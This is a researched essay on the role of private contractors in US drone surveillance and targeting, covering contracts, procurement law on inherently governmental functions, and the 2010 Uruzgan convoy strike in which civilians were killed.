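# Private contractors in targeting and surveillance decisions

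## Where contractors work between a sensor and a strike

Governments hire private companies for much of the work that leads up to a military strike, a detention or the surveillance of a particular person. Some of the companies' employees watch drone video and write down what they see. Others fly the drones, compile descriptions of people and places that a force may attack, or run the software that sorts the imagery. The word "contractor" covers both the companies and their individual employees. US law reserves the decision to strike for government personnel, so a company's employee never formally gives the order. An employee can influence a decision only through the approver, the person whose agreement is required for a strike, a detention or an act of surveillance.

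*Reaping the rewards*, a 2015 article from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, describes the job of one such employee, whom it calls John. A private company paid him to watch drone footage of a distant battlefield in twelve-hour shifts at Hurlburt Field, an Air Force base in Florida. If he thought he saw a weapon, or anyone doing something suspicious, he had to type it into a chat channel that the drone's crew was reading. "Every call I make is a gamble, and I'm betting their life," he said of the people on his screen.

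Several questions about contractors like John depend a good deal on where they work in the sequence from sensor to strike, and on who listens to them. One is whether John has weaker legal duties than the airman at the next desk. Others are who supervises him, how closely, and what consequences he or his employer would face if he refused to give an approval, or a judgement that an approval depends on. Another is whether using contractors makes packing easier for the government that hires him. Packing means choosing or replacing the people who hold approval posts, or the people who advise them, so that approval is assured.

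### From the video to the order

US forces divide an attack into six steps, which they call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Somebody notices a possible target, establishes what and where it is, and keeps it in view. A commander then decides whether to attack and with what, a crew fires, and analysts examine the result. With drones, the early steps can take weeks. Analysts told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that they spent 80 to 85 per cent of their time on long-term surveillance in which very little happened. They spend much of that time building a "pattern of life", a picture of what is normal in a place, which helps them notice unusual movements.

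*Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton, 2016), a study for the Pentagon, defines the main jobs. A pilot controls the flight, a sensor operator controls the cameras and other instruments, and intelligence analysts interpret what the aircraft collects. For large drones, the analysts usually work apart from the crew, in what the military calls processing, exploitation and dissemination. John said that such a unit at Hurlburt Field had only three or four people. One watched the video in near real time. Another, the screener, decided which observations to type into the chat. A geospatial analyst checked the images against other data.

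The screener types observations into a chat program called mIRC, and the pilot and sensor operator read them, usually at a different base. A mission intelligence coordinator helps make sure the crew doesn't miss anything important in the chat. The coordinator typically works at the crew's base and talks to them through a headset. The analysts can also message the coordinator privately, in a "whisper chat", to try out a tentative reading before the crew sees it. John valued this because he found an observation hard to take back once it reached the main channel. He told the reporters that anything a screener says "is going to be interpreted in the most hostile way". He compared himself to a citizen who rings the police about a dangerous man, because the officers arrive trusting the caller and ready for a threat.

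In the 2010 mission that ended in a mistaken strike on an Afghan convoy, a company's screener in Florida sent written reports to the drone pilot in Nevada, who relayed the information to an Army unit in Afghanistan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011). The captain who ordered the strike had no direct contact with the screener. A ground commander in that position gets the screener's judgement second-hand, mixed with the drone crew's own interpretation of the same pictures.

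Formally, a strike needs the agreement of the ground commander who calls for it and of the pilot, who commands the flight and bears formal responsibility for any attack. Both are military posts, and Norton notes that only uniformed officers can hold positions of command. The video analyst, the screener and the coordinator do not have to consent. An Air Force spokesman also told the Los Angeles Times that someone in uniform had to review any contractor analysis that contributed to a targeting decision.

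The value of that review depends on whether the reviewer knows more than the person under review. One company analyst told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism that experienced contractors often acted as a "right-hand man", and that government leaders "lean on those people to make better mission related decisions". He may have overstated this a little, since he was selling his expertise, but the reason he and his colleagues gave is believable. Airmen often join straight from high school, and the Air Force tends to move them elsewhere by the time they are competent at reading video. Company analysts are nearly all former military people, older, and more likely to keep doing the same kind of work. An officer can outrank such an analyst and still have no good reason to overrule him on whether a grey shape is a rifle or a broom.

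The analysts gave different accounts of their role after an approver has authorised force. John said analysts in his unit usually played a lesser part at that stage. Their video arrived slightly later than the crew's, and when things moved fast the military personnel would "cut the screener out entirely". Another company analyst said his unit kept confirming that the weapon was locked on the right target, and that video analysts could, in some circumstances, tell the crew to abort. Practice probably varied between units. Where it resembled the second account, a company employee who held no approval post had something close to a veto in the last moments before a strike.

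Surveillance of a person involves fewer steps. Someone proposes the person, an approver authorises the surveillance, and others collect the information. Companies have certainly taken on the collection. The Kenyan publication The Elephant (2020) carried an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, into private surveillance aircraft at Manda Bay, a US base on Kenya's coast. The reporters put up an antenna to record flights, and compared flight-tracking data with the locations of US airstrikes in Somalia compiled by Airwars, a British non-profit that records reports of civilian deaths. A company-owned Gulfstream jet had circled over a small part of the Lower Shabelle region on 1 and 5 February 2019, and again on 9 March. On 6 and 11 February and 11 March, US strikes hit areas that the jet had apparently surveyed.

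US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs American military operations on the continent, said that those strikes killed 31 militants. Airwars had gathered reports of 13 civilian deaths on 11 February and of between one and seven on 11 March. The link between the jet and the strikes is circumstantial. The jet flew over the strike locations a few days beforehand, as one would expect if its data fed the planning, but this does not show what the planners used. AFRICOM would not discuss particular aircraft or companies.

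It is less clear in this case who proposed and who authorised the surveillance, because OCCRP could not establish which US agency had hired the jet's owner. There is a hint about who did the proposing in a job advertisement from AEVEX Aerospace, another company with aircraft at Manda Bay. It sought analysts to build patterns of life and target descriptions and to assess battle damage. A target description is a step short of a nomination, though a nomination would probably need one. AFRICOM told OCCRP, in a statement that The Elephant reprinted, that a company's personnel could make technical decisions such as routing the aircraft, but that only a military member could decide to target a particular objective. Together with the accounts from Hurlburt Field, this puts company employees at work in all six steps of the kill chain, but without authority to decide to attack.

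### Three ways to hire

The simplest arrangement is a staffing contract, under which a company's employees work inside a government unit alongside its own staff. Air Force Special Operations Command has hired a series of companies this way. In 2007 it hired SAIC, a large defence company, for what a contracting document called "intelligence support to direct combat operations", and SAIC placed 202 people in the command. SAIC lost the renewal in 2011 to a smaller company, MacAulay-Brown, which asked for $60 million over three years and had to provide 187 analysts. Zel Technologies took over in January 2015, at $12 million for the first year. Its contract called for fewer analysts overall but more imagery specialists, over 100 of them according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The private firms tracking terror targets at heart of US drone wars*.

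MacAulay-Brown stayed on under Zel as a supplier of specialists, and individual analysts commonly moved to whichever company held the work. An analyst could therefore keep the same job for eight years while the employer changed twice. MacAulay-Brown's contract barred its people from holding a position of command or supervision over military or civilian personnel. This rule defined the contractors' formal relation to those personnel at Hurlburt Field, but it did not change the informal role of the "right-hand man."

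The other armed services also contracted for analysts. In 2010, Special Operations Command gave L-3 Communications a five-year, $155 million contract for imagery analysis. That same year, the Army gave a translation company a million-dollar contract that included imagery analysis in Afghanistan.

In a company-run service, the company supplies and operates everything, including the aircraft. In October 2022, SMX, a technology company based in Virginia, announced that it had won a task order (an order for work under a broader contract) for such a service from AFRICOM, in a competition open to more than 30 companies (SMX, 2022). The order, called AFRICOM Reconnaissance Intelligence Exploitation Services (ARIES), has an estimated value of $2.3 billion if the government takes up every option. SMX leads the team, and General Atomics' *GA-ASI Teams with SMX to Win ARIES Task Order* (2022) describes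 the company, which makes the MQ-9A Reaper drone, as a major subcontractor. General Atomics provides six MQ-9As that it owns and operates, in an arrangement that can run through 2029, according to Shephard Media's *MQ-9As to continue AFRICOM support under new task order*. AEVEX Aerospace supplies the analysts and committed to placing them in several African countries over seven years.

At Hurlburt Field, a company's analyst sat among airmen and typed to an Air Force crew. Under ARIES, by contrast, one company holds the contract, another flies the drone and a third interprets the pictures, so much of the communication between sensor and commander can take place among company employees before anyone in uniform joins it. SMX has since won an even larger order of the same general type. The trade site GovConWire reported that this surveillance task order, for Special Operations Command Pacific,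 is worth up to $3.2 billion and could run through 2031 (Edwards, 2024).

Company pilots are an old feature of drone flying. General Atomics supplied some of the pilots for the Predator's first sorties, according to the defence writer Richard Whittle. What has become less clear is whether they fly armed aircraft. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism wrote in 2015 that only military personnel did so. By January 2016 Kels (2016), in *Contractors in the “Kill Chain”?*, was discussing newspaper reports that the Air Force had awarded service contracts which included operating Reapers. Then in 2020 AFRICOM told OCCRP that contractors "may operate an armed drone" but "cannot make the decision to deploy the weapon system". Perhaps practice had changed in those five years, or perhaps the 2015 description was too neat to begin with. Either way, in East Africa the line between company and military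 no longer ran at the aircraft's controls. (The announcements of the ARIES order speak of surveillance and analysis, and do not present its six aircraft as armed.)

Software vendors supply the systems that rank or propose targets, and often the engineers who run them. ECS Federal, a technology services company, held a $142 million contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying artificial intelligence to military imagery. It seems to have served partly as a conduit for Silicon Valley companies, since official summaries of its contracts showed how they were supplying the military with tools to analyse images from satellites and Reaper drones. Poulson reports in *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased* that every trace of the contract later disappeared from both of the government's public spending databases, and that the official list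 of deleted contracts has no entry for it.

### How many people, and how anyone knows

In 2011 the Air Force told the Los Angeles Times that keeping a single Predator drone in the air for 24 hours took about 168 people, compared with fewer than 100 for an F-16 fighter mission. David Deptula, the general who had overseen the Air Force's expansion of drone intelligence, estimated in 2010 that the average round-the-clock patrol required 10 pilots and 30 video analysts. The number of daily patrols rose from five in 2004 to 65 in 2014, which at Deptula's ratio would have required nearly 2,000 video analysts. By 2015 drones and spy planes were recording about 1,100 hours of video a day, and the Air Force said it was considering using more analysts from private companies to keep up.

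Company employees were still a minority. In 2015 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimated that about one in ten of the people who processed this intelligence for the Air Force were civilians, including government employees as well as company staff. John guessed that contractors made up about an eighth of the analysts supporting special operations at Hurlburt Field.

A unit of three or four people has one screener. When that screener is a contractor, the crew reading the chat depends on him, whatever the proportion of contractors elsewhere.

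Other headcounts from the period are inconsistent. Air Force Special Operations Command said in 2011 that it had 165 civilians analysing video and other intelligence, fewer than either the 202 in SAIC's contract or the 187 in MacAulay-Brown's. Meanwhile, SAIC was advertising that 450 of its employees analysed battlefield video for that command and other units, and BAE Systems later claimed to have more than 370 people doing the same work. The contract figures deserve the most trust because they reflect what the government was paying for, while companies looking for recruits and customers have an incentive to round up.

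The contract figures are public because reporters spent six months searching for them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Identifying the companies involved in Pentagon drone operations* (2015) describes their method. The team loaded more than eight million Defense Department transaction records from 2009 to 2014 into its own database and filtered them for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance work. Each record gave the buyer, the company, the sum and a contract number. The reporters used those numbers to look up contract documents on the government's site for business opportunities, and filed Freedom of Information requests where the site had none. They also searched LinkedIn and similar sites for people who described themselves as screeners or video analysts, and compared their employers with the companies in the spending data.

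The Bureau of Investigative Journalism named ten companies. It had traced the contracting histories of eight and linked two more to imagery analysis. Its account of its method groups the evidence by case, and the cases do not match the ten companies one for one. In eight cases, the reporters found both payments and documents describing the work. In three cases, job advertisements and other published material showed a company providing video analysts, but the reporters found no matching payment. The work may have been part of a broader contract or a subcontract, or the government may have classified the transactions. All of the CIA's contracts remained classified, which leaves a large gap because the Los Angeles Times had reported four years earlier that contractors were especially common at the agency. The count of ten companies is therefore a minimum. None of the companies gave the reporters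 a statement. An Air Force spokeswoman said that active-duty and government civilian personnel oversaw the contractors' work continually and in real time.

All these headcounts date from 2015 or earlier, so they don't show the size of the present workforce. Laura Dickinson, a specialist in military contracting at George Washington University, said at the time that the Pentagon published quarterly counts of contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, but that she knew of nothing similar for drone operations. *Drone, Inc*, an undated report by the corporate watchdog CorpWatch, likewise says that no known official system tracks the companies' role. Even Norton's study of how to staff drones did not cover intelligence analysts.

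Contract values give a rough sense of the later growth. Zel's analysts cost Air Force Special Operations Command $12 million in their first year, while ARIES would average about $330 million a year if every option is exercised. The two figures are not directly comparable, because ARIES also pays for aircraft and the people who fly them.

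## The legal line between advising and deciding

None of these contracts could lawfully have given a company the decision to strike. US law reserves some work, called inherently governmental functions, for government personnel. The rule is part of procurement law, which governs what the government buys and how, so the same official list covers both commanding military forces and controlling the Treasury's accounts.

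### The sources of the rule, and what survived 2025

The Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998 defines a function as inherently governmental if it is "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees have to perform it. This includes work that involves discretion in applying the government's authority, or value judgements in making its decisions. The definition's examples include binding the United States "to take or not to take some action", advancing its interests by military action, and significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons. The executive branch explains the definition most fully in the Office of Federal Procurement Policy's *Policy Letter 11-01, Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions* (2011).

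A decision to kill someone with a missile fits all of these. But the definition does not normally include gathering information for officials or giving them advice, opinions or recommendations, and most of what contractors do in the kill chain looks like one or the other.

The procurement office wrote the Policy Letter because Congress had asked its parent, the White House budget office, for a single definition that every agency could use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, the procurement office kept the FAIR Act's definition and added two tests for identifying inherently governmental functions. It also attached a list of examples. About 30,000 of the roughly 30,350 respondents to the draft sent the same form letter asking the office to reserve all security functions and all intelligence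 activities for federal employees. That would have barred companies from doing John's job. The office added combat and some security work close to combat to the list, but in intelligence it reserved only the "direction and control" of operations.

The Letter applies to defence as well as to civilian departments. The office had mistakenly addressed it only to the heads of civilian departments, and the Office of Management and Budget issued a correction in *Management and Budget Office February 13, 2012* (2012).

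The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for most federal purchasing, applies the principle by requiring an official to determine in writing, before an agency invites bids, that none of the work is inherently governmental. The official must give this determination to the contracting officer, who alone can change, enforce or end a contract. The Defense Department's supplement to the regulation, in *207.503 Policy*, requires its officials to prepare the determination using the department's Instruction 1100.22. That instruction, which the department amended in *DODI 1100.22 Change 1* (2017), contains the procedures for dividing work among military personnel, civilian officials and private companies.

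In 2025 the government began rewriting the whole regulation. That September, the council of officials who maintain it published new wording for the relevant part, as announced in *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text for Parts 7, 24, and 44* (2025). The law firm Wiley's *Decoding the FAR Overhaul* describes a two-phase process in which agencies first adopt the new wording through "class deviations", or standing permissions to depart from the published regulation. A year into the overhaul, the law firm Covington observed that the government was still applying it part by part.

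An agency might therefore be using either the old wording or the new, but the difference matters little for contractors in the kill chain. Schwabe's *Part 7—Acquisition Planning* (2025), a law firm's line-by-line comparison of the two, shows that the new version keeps the ban, the written determination, and the entries for commanding military forces and for directing and controlling intelligence operations. Neither version mentions combat, although the procurement office had said in 2011 that it would work to align the regulation with its Letter. The regulation's list is expressly incomplete, so the omission doesn't open combat to companies, but the clearest statement on the subject remains in the Letter, which has less legal force.

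The FAIR Act is a statute, so a rewritten regulation cannot alter it. The Policy Letter's standing is less certain. It rests on the procurement office's own legal authority to set policy, and the new wording on inherently governmental functions neither adopts nor cancels it. Even in 2011 it was only guidance, and the office wrote that it created no right enforceable in court. It is still the most detailed official attempt to say when advice becomes a decision.

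### How much influence is too much

Agencies are supposed to apply the Letter's tests to any work that neither a statute nor the list classifies. One test concerns the nature of the work. Arresting someone or sentencing them to prison is an exercise of sovereign power, however little choice the official has. The office admitted that the value of this test "may be limited".

The discretion test is more useful here. Under this test, work is inherently governmental if whoever does it can commit the government to one course of action among several, unless existing rules set the range of acceptable decisions and subject them to meaningful oversight, including an official's final approval when necessary.

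Most contractors in the kill chain do not commit the government to any action, so what the office wrote about influence matters most for them. A contractor may develop options, or carry out a course of action that somebody else chose, provided that an official "has the ability to override the contractor's action". But the contractor's involvement must not be so extensive, or the contractor's product so close to the final one, "as to effectively preempt" the official's decision. An organisation chart is enough to show whether an officer can override an analyst, but finding out whether the analyst has pre-empted the officer requires knowing what the officer understood at the time, how long he had to think, and whether he had any information besides the analyst's word.

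The office seems to have understood this, because its guidance on pre-emption is mostly about such conditions. An agency needs enough trained staff of its own to make "independent and informed evaluations" of the contractor's work. It should also consider whether time pressure or the "operational environment" might restrict an official's power of final approval. If so, having government personnel do the work may be the only way to keep control.

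The office also warned that an official's approval could not be a "rubber stamp", by which it meant approval given when the government is "completely dependent on the contractor's superior knowledge" and cannot judge the draft independently or consider alternatives. The passage is about estimating prices, but the office said the same principle held in other situations where officials approve documents that contractors have prepared. The description is also a fairly good fit for an airman who has just learned to read drone video and sits beside a company analyst who has done it for eight years.

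Procurement law limits the use of closer supervision as a remedy. If officials direct a company's employees as though they were government staff, the contract can become one for "personal services", which generally needs specific permission from Congress. The office told agencies not to contract work out if keeping control of it would require that much supervision. Where Congress has given permission, the regulation's section on inherently governmental functions does not apply, as Schwabe's comparison confirms for both versions.

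Some respondents to the draft proposed a "principal-agent" test, which would treat work as inherently governmental whenever having an outsider do it would create serious risks because the government could not be sure of controlling the outsider. The office rejected the test, partly because it might cause confusion and partly because it probably wouldn't identify significantly different functions. The second reason may hold for most office work, but it is weaker for the screener, whose judgements can contribute to a death within minutes and who usually knows the video better than the person relying on him. The proposed test would have addressed that problem directly, while the existing one addresses it only through the idea of pre-emption.

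Kels, a reserve Air Force lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argued that the law of war's distinction between civilians and fighters does not mark the boundary between advising and deciding. A civilian can take a direct part in hostilities, and so lose protection from attack, while doing work that procurement law lets a company do. The Pentagon's idea of combat is considerably narrower. It reserves combat operations for the military, and Kels quoted a departmental definition of them as "deliberate destructive and/or disruptive action" against an enemy. That obviously covers firing a missile but probably not watching a house for three weeks so that someone else can fire one, although an enemy might reasonably see little difference between the two.

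Kels has the stronger legal argument, so how closely a contractor's work is tied to a strike doesn't settle whether the government was allowed to contract out that work.

### Four contractors, one test

A contractor who only labels video, such as by noting that a figure is an adult man who seems to be carrying a rifle, is gathering information, so the definition would normally exclude this work. The drone's crew can see the video and disagree, so the pilot can treat the label as one opinion among several. But a ground commander may have only a relayed description, as the captain did in the 2010 convoy strike, and the label can then be nearly all the evidence the commander has.

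The procurement office meant its guidance to separate fact-finding, which contractors may do, from binding decisions based on those facts, which they may not make. In targeting, a factual finding can come very close to being the decision. If an officer has already decided to attack anyone who is armed and approaching his troops, a contractor who determines whether an approaching person is holding a rifle settles most of what remains to be decided.

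A contractor has fairly strong legal grounds for recommending a target. The office said that contractors "routinely, and properly" use discretion in giving advice, and that this includes emphasising some conclusions over others. A company analyst may therefore argue hard for striking a particular compound. He would cross the line, if at all, by producing a file so complete that the officer only had to sign it. Such a file might identify the man, give his location, explain why he is a lawful target and propose a time. It is still a recommendation if another analyst has gone through the same video or the officer sends it back with questions. Otherwise, the officer authorises it while exercising very little judgement.

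The third contractor ranks possible targets for a junior officer, and of the four he seems the most likely to break the rule while appearing to comply with it. Formally, the officer has full power to decide, and she can ignore the list or start with the ninth name. But she would need a good reason to prefer that name, and the contractor ranks the targets because she has no time to review the material herself. She may also never learn about the people he left out.

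The Letter requires agencies to confirm, before awarding a contract, that the company's role will not prevent "senior agency management" from considering options or changing course. This safeguard suits a headquarters that has hired consultants, but it does little to help a lieutenant working with contractors on a night shift.

A contractor's power to call off a strike, if it is a real veto, is a decision for the government, because the definition covers binding the United States "not to take" an action as well as to take one. Many people would find this the least troubling of the four cases, since the contractor's mistakes would normally leave someone alive, though they could also leave soldiers on the ground without help. He is only advising if the crew may disregard his call, but if standing orders oblige them to abort whenever he tells them to, he is making a choice that no official can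 review in the seconds available.

A defender of letting a contractor halt a strike could argue that the orders limit his decisions, for instance to cases where a child appears in view, and that a commander can usually order the strike again later. That defence is reasonable, and it would probably succeed if the conditions were in writing. An informal understanding that the crew always listens to the contractor would be much harder to defend, and at least one analyst's account of his unit sounds closer to that.

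### The corporal at Najaf

Laura Dickinson, a specialist in military contracting, noted in Just Security's *Drones and Contractor Mission Creep* that the US military says it will not let contractors engage in offensive combat or let drone contractors select targets. She used an incident from Iraq to explain how the legal categories can fail even though the formal rules look clear.

In 2004 an angry crowd gathered in Najaf around a building of the Coalition Provisional Authority, the US-led administration of occupied Iraq. Armed security contractors were guarding the building. A 25-year-old marine corporal, who may have been the only American in uniform at the base, was there to install communications equipment. When the crowd appeared to turn violent, he seems to have asked the contractors what he should do.

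Accounts of the incident differ, and Dickinson claimed only that the chain of command was "at best ambiguous". The corporal represented the US military, but the guards were older and far more experienced, and she asked which side was supervising the other.

The comparison with drone analysts is imperfect because the guards at Najaf were armed and facing a crowd that might attack them, while a video analyst in Florida is in no danger and has no weapon to fire. Even the Policy Letter, which came seven years later, lets contractors defend themselves and others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The corporal's position is still relevant. He had the formal authority to give orders but little basis for knowing which to give, so he turned to the people who seemed to know. Dickinson saw the same risk in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's finding that officials "lean" on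 experienced contractors. She asked whether such contractors were in practice making the targeting decisions that official policy denies them, and answered that it was "very hard to say".

Part of the reason is that the government makes its assessment before the company has sent anyone, when the written determination goes to the contracting officer with the description of the work. The regulation rightly requires the official to emphasise how far "conditions and facts" will restrict the discretion of the people using the contractor's work. But at that stage nobody knows whether the officer working alongside the contractor will have two years' experience or two months', or which of the company's people an officer will come to rely on most. The official can only check formal authority, such as whether the contract bars the company's people from supervising military personnel, as MacAulay-Brown's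 did.

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy also told agencies to keep reviewing contractors' work after the award, in connection with their inventories of service contracts. An inventory can show what functions companies perform and where, but it is poorly suited to finding out who persuaded whom in a particular case. Outsiders can do little to fill that gap because the Letter creates no enforceable rights, although the regulation lets budget office officials review and change an agency's view of what is inherently governmental. Dickinson acknowledged that military lawyers might be checking all this carefully and regularly, and said "it would be nice to know". She wanted the Pentagon to publish figures on drone contractors, and Congress to create a permanent inspector general for contracting in conflicts.

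Published figures on the number of contractors would be useful, but they wouldn't measure how much officers rely on them. An inspector could count how often officers reject what company analysts tell them, but a low count could mean either that officers defer out of ignorance or that the analysts are almost always right. To tell which, the inspector would need cases in which the analyst was wrong and the officer had some chance of noticing, along with a record of what each of them saw and said.

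## The Uruzgan strike of February 2010

The mistaken strike on an Afghan convoy on 21 February 2010 left something close to such a record, although in this case the analyst's assessment was more accurate than that of the people she was advising. US Special Forces called in helicopters against three vehicles in southern Afghanistan, whose occupants all turned out to be civilians. Major General Timothy McHale investigated for the Army, and the Pentagon released more than 2,000 pages of his file in 2011 after the American Civil Liberties Union sued.

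The geographer Derek Gregory worked through that file for a long essay, which begins with *Under Afghan Skies (1)* on Geographical Imaginations. He warned that the file has serious gaps. The Pentagon has released neither the drone's video nor the full chat log, and the file contains no testimony from the sensor operator who aimed the cameras. The surviving parts of the screeners' messages come mostly from the drone crew's recorded conversation and a chat printout that an intelligence sergeant read aloud to the investigators.

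### Who was watching, and who could talk to whom

The ground commander, a captain, had landed before dawn near the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province, with a twelve-member team and about 50 Afghan police and soldiers. They were looking for a bomb factory. Almost at once they intercepted radio messages calling fighters together for an attack, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)*. At 4.54 a.m. a gunship overhead began tracking three vehicles a few kilometres to the north. Before anyone in Florida had reported anything about the vehicles, the captain's air controller, an Air Force sergeant who spoke to the aircraft for him, replied that "those vehicles are bad" and that they would have to work on "trying to get enough to engage".

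A Predator drone joined the gunship about fifteen minutes later, and watched alone after the gunship ran low on fuel. The Predator's pilot, sensor operator and mission intelligence coordinator sat at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, while the screeners watched the same video at Hurlburt Field. The primary screener told McHale that she worked for SAIC, and she oversaw six enlisted analysts, including her husband, according to the Los Angeles Times. Gregory gives her employer as SCRC, but a spokeswoman for SAIC confirmed to the newspaper that the screener worked there. The terms of MacAulay-Brown's later contract with the same command would have barred her from supervising the analysts.

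The coordinator in Nevada read her chat messages out to his crew, and the pilot chose what to radio to the air controller, who told the captain. The captain's team had decided not to carry the portable receiver that would have given them the video and the chat. The drone crew didn't know this, so the pilot had no particular reason to think his wording mattered as much as it did. Officers at a command post in Kandahar could also watch the video and exchange chat messages with the screeners.

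The video was poor for everyone watching it. It was in infrared for most of the night, and the sensor operator usually kept the camera on the leading pickup, whose visible passengers were all male. The women were in the other two vehicles. The primary screener explained that her team could see most of the passengers only when the vehicles stopped and people got out.

### From children to "adolescents"

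At 5.34 the screeners reported a "possible weapon" on a "military-aged male" in the back of the pickup. US forces used the term "military-aged male" for men they thought old enough to fight, and McHale later recommended banning it because it had come to imply hostility. The pilot passed the report on immediately, but said "possible rifle" instead of "possible weapon".

Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* gives an almost minute-by-minute account of how the crew responded to reports of children. At 5.36 the screeners reported at least one child near an SUV, and by 5.38 they had counted two. The sensor operator swore and doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour. The pilot asked why the screeners were "so quick to call" children but not a rifle. He told the air controller about the children, but described them as "two possible children".

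The pilot told McHale that the crew added "possible" when it was unsure of a screener's report. The sergeant who read out the printout later maintained that before the strike every such report had been only "possible". But none of the messages he read out contained the word, and the pilot had complained at the time that the screener hadn't used it. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, argues that the crew had no authority to change the analysts' reports, even if it had not seen the children itself.

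At 5.40 the screeners in Florida wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. A minute later the pilot radioed the air controller that his crew had seen the "potential use of human shields". He and the sensor operator thought they had seen a scuffle at the pickup, and they didn't check with the screeners. The crew may have been reinterpreting the message about the child or describing something else.

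The travellers stopped to pray soon after 6.15. The screeners identified an adolescent near the SUV, and the sensor operator replied that "teenagers can fight". During the same stop, the crew and the screeners agreed that they could see two weapons. Holder writes that the passengers had no weapons, in which case both groups were mistaken. Gregory is less categorical, pointing out that rifles are common in Afghanistan, so a few among so many men would have proved little.

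Just before seven, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The primary screener talked this over with one of her video analysts, and at 7.10 she typed that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area". The coordinator answered that they might be flanking, or circling round to attack from the side. She wrote back that they were "too far away from blue forces", meaning the military's own side, "to be flanking". He replied that the jets had spooked them earlier.

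Nobody told the air controller what she thought. At 7.19 the coordinator suggested to his own crew that the people in the vehicles might have "called it off", but he did not say that the idea was hers, and he dropped it when the pilot thought he saw the vehicles turning south. The pilot then radioed that the road was trending south. He later told McHale that treating the vehicles as a possible flanking force had been "the most conservative call", because it protected the troops on the ground. Her message was probably the most damaging of all her messages to lose, since the captain ordered the strike believing that the vehicles were completing an encirclement of his men.

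At 7.38 the pilot relayed the screeners' count of 21 military-aged males, no females and two possible children. The air controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed about twelve, and the pilot radioed "early teens" before the screeners gave their view. The screeners then agreed on "adolescents" and soon cut the number to one. The air controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous", although no child with a weapon appears in the surviving messages.

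The primary screener, at Hurlburt Field, had some part in this change. According to the Los Angeles Times, she told McHale she had begun calling the children adolescents after deciding that they looked between 7 and 13. The air controller at Khod told him that an adolescent was someone of 15, "a young adult", and so took a word she used for children as young as 7 to mean someone of fighting age.

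One officer, Captain Brad Cowan, the military lawyer at Kandahar, took the screeners' messages seriously. Shortly after eight, he read a printout of the chat and watched the video. He reasoned that anyone the screeners could recognise as a child in such a poor picture must be fairly young. He also saw no sign of hostile intent, and he advised his commander that there were not enough grounds for a strike. A colonel at Bagram, the next headquarters up, had just telephoned to press for one, but the officers at Kandahar chose to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

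The captain at Khod knew nothing about this. His team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the batteries. To reach him, staff at Kandahar would have had to type a message to the drone crew, whose pilot would have radioed the air controller to ask the captain to turn on a satellite phone. At about 8.45 two Kiowa helicopters attacked on the captain's authority. By then the vehicles were 11 to 21 kilometres from his men, depending on the estimate.

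### The dead and the reprimands

U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) put the toll at up to 23 killed and 12 injured. A year later, the Los Angeles Times reported at least 15 dead. The figures seem to differ because they come from separate counts. Holder notes that elders from the victims' villages identified 23 people, while American investigators identified only 15 or 16. The Army nevertheless made condolence payments of $5,000 for each of 23 deaths, which suggests that it did not seriously dispute the elders' figure.

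General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded US and NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior ones at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior officers. A reprimand usually effectively ends an officer's career, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths*. McHale had criticised both the command posts and the drone crew, whose reporting he found "inaccurate and unprofessional". As an Army investigator, he could not recommend discipline for an Air Force crew, so he called on the Air Force to hold its own inquiry.

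Brigadier General Robert Otto, who led that inquiry, judged the crew less harshly. He accepted that its "faulty communications clouded the picture", but found its actions otherwise professional and saw no improper bias towards using force. SAIC still employed the primary screener when the Los Angeles Times asked in 2011.

### Whether the contract made her cautious

After the strike, Army Special Operations Command questioned whether contractors who analysed drone video had a "potential conflict of interest". It suggested that a civilian might avoid making "a definitive call" for fear of liability or "negative contractual action" if wrong information led to a strike. The command had its own stake in the matter, since the Special Forces team at Khod belonged to it.

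Some of the testimony supports the command. The primary screener told McHale that before making an assessment she had to be "100 per cent OK with that decision". If the Air Force complained about her performance, she said, her employer would step in to correct it. Geographical Imaginations gives this commercial relationship as one reason for her caution and the quality of the video as another. The drone crew's commanding officer also complained to the investigators that the screeners were reluctant to be definite.

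Her reports fit the theory only in part. She hedged about weapons, but she also told McHale that it was impossible to tell from the video what the men were carrying. She was definite enough about the children to annoy the crew. She also contradicted Air Force personnel by rejecting the idea that the vehicles were flanking, even though an Air Force complaint could get her into trouble with SAIC.

The command's argument fits better if the contractor feared blame for a wrongful strike. Such a contractor would be slow to report a rifle and quick to report a child, which is roughly what the pilot accused the screeners of doing. If her contract pushed her in that direction, it pushed her towards a more accurate account than the crew's. But the contract probably doesn't explain much, because the video analyst she had discussed the vehicles' route with agreed with her, and complained to McHale that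 the crew "were very quick to disregard our assessments". If the six analysts under her were all enlisted, as the Los Angeles Times reported, this analyst had no company's interests to consider.

McHale rejected the command's argument. He recognised that a contractor has a corporate interest distinct from the military's, but he found "no action or inaction by screeners that negatively influenced the engagement". He placed much of the blame on the drone crew's failure to pass on screeners' assessments that he believed could have prevented the strike. One of his investigators counted 13 passages in the transcript in which the crew modified what the screeners had reported.

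This evidence also counts against a later claim by Major Keric Clanahan, an Air Force lawyer, that the decision to strike "was largely based upon" a contractor's analysis. Gregory calls the claim erroneous in Geographical Imaginations, and he seems to be right, because the captain never received the most important part of that analysis. By the procurement office's standard, the contractor was clearly advising, since the crew could override her and repeatedly did.

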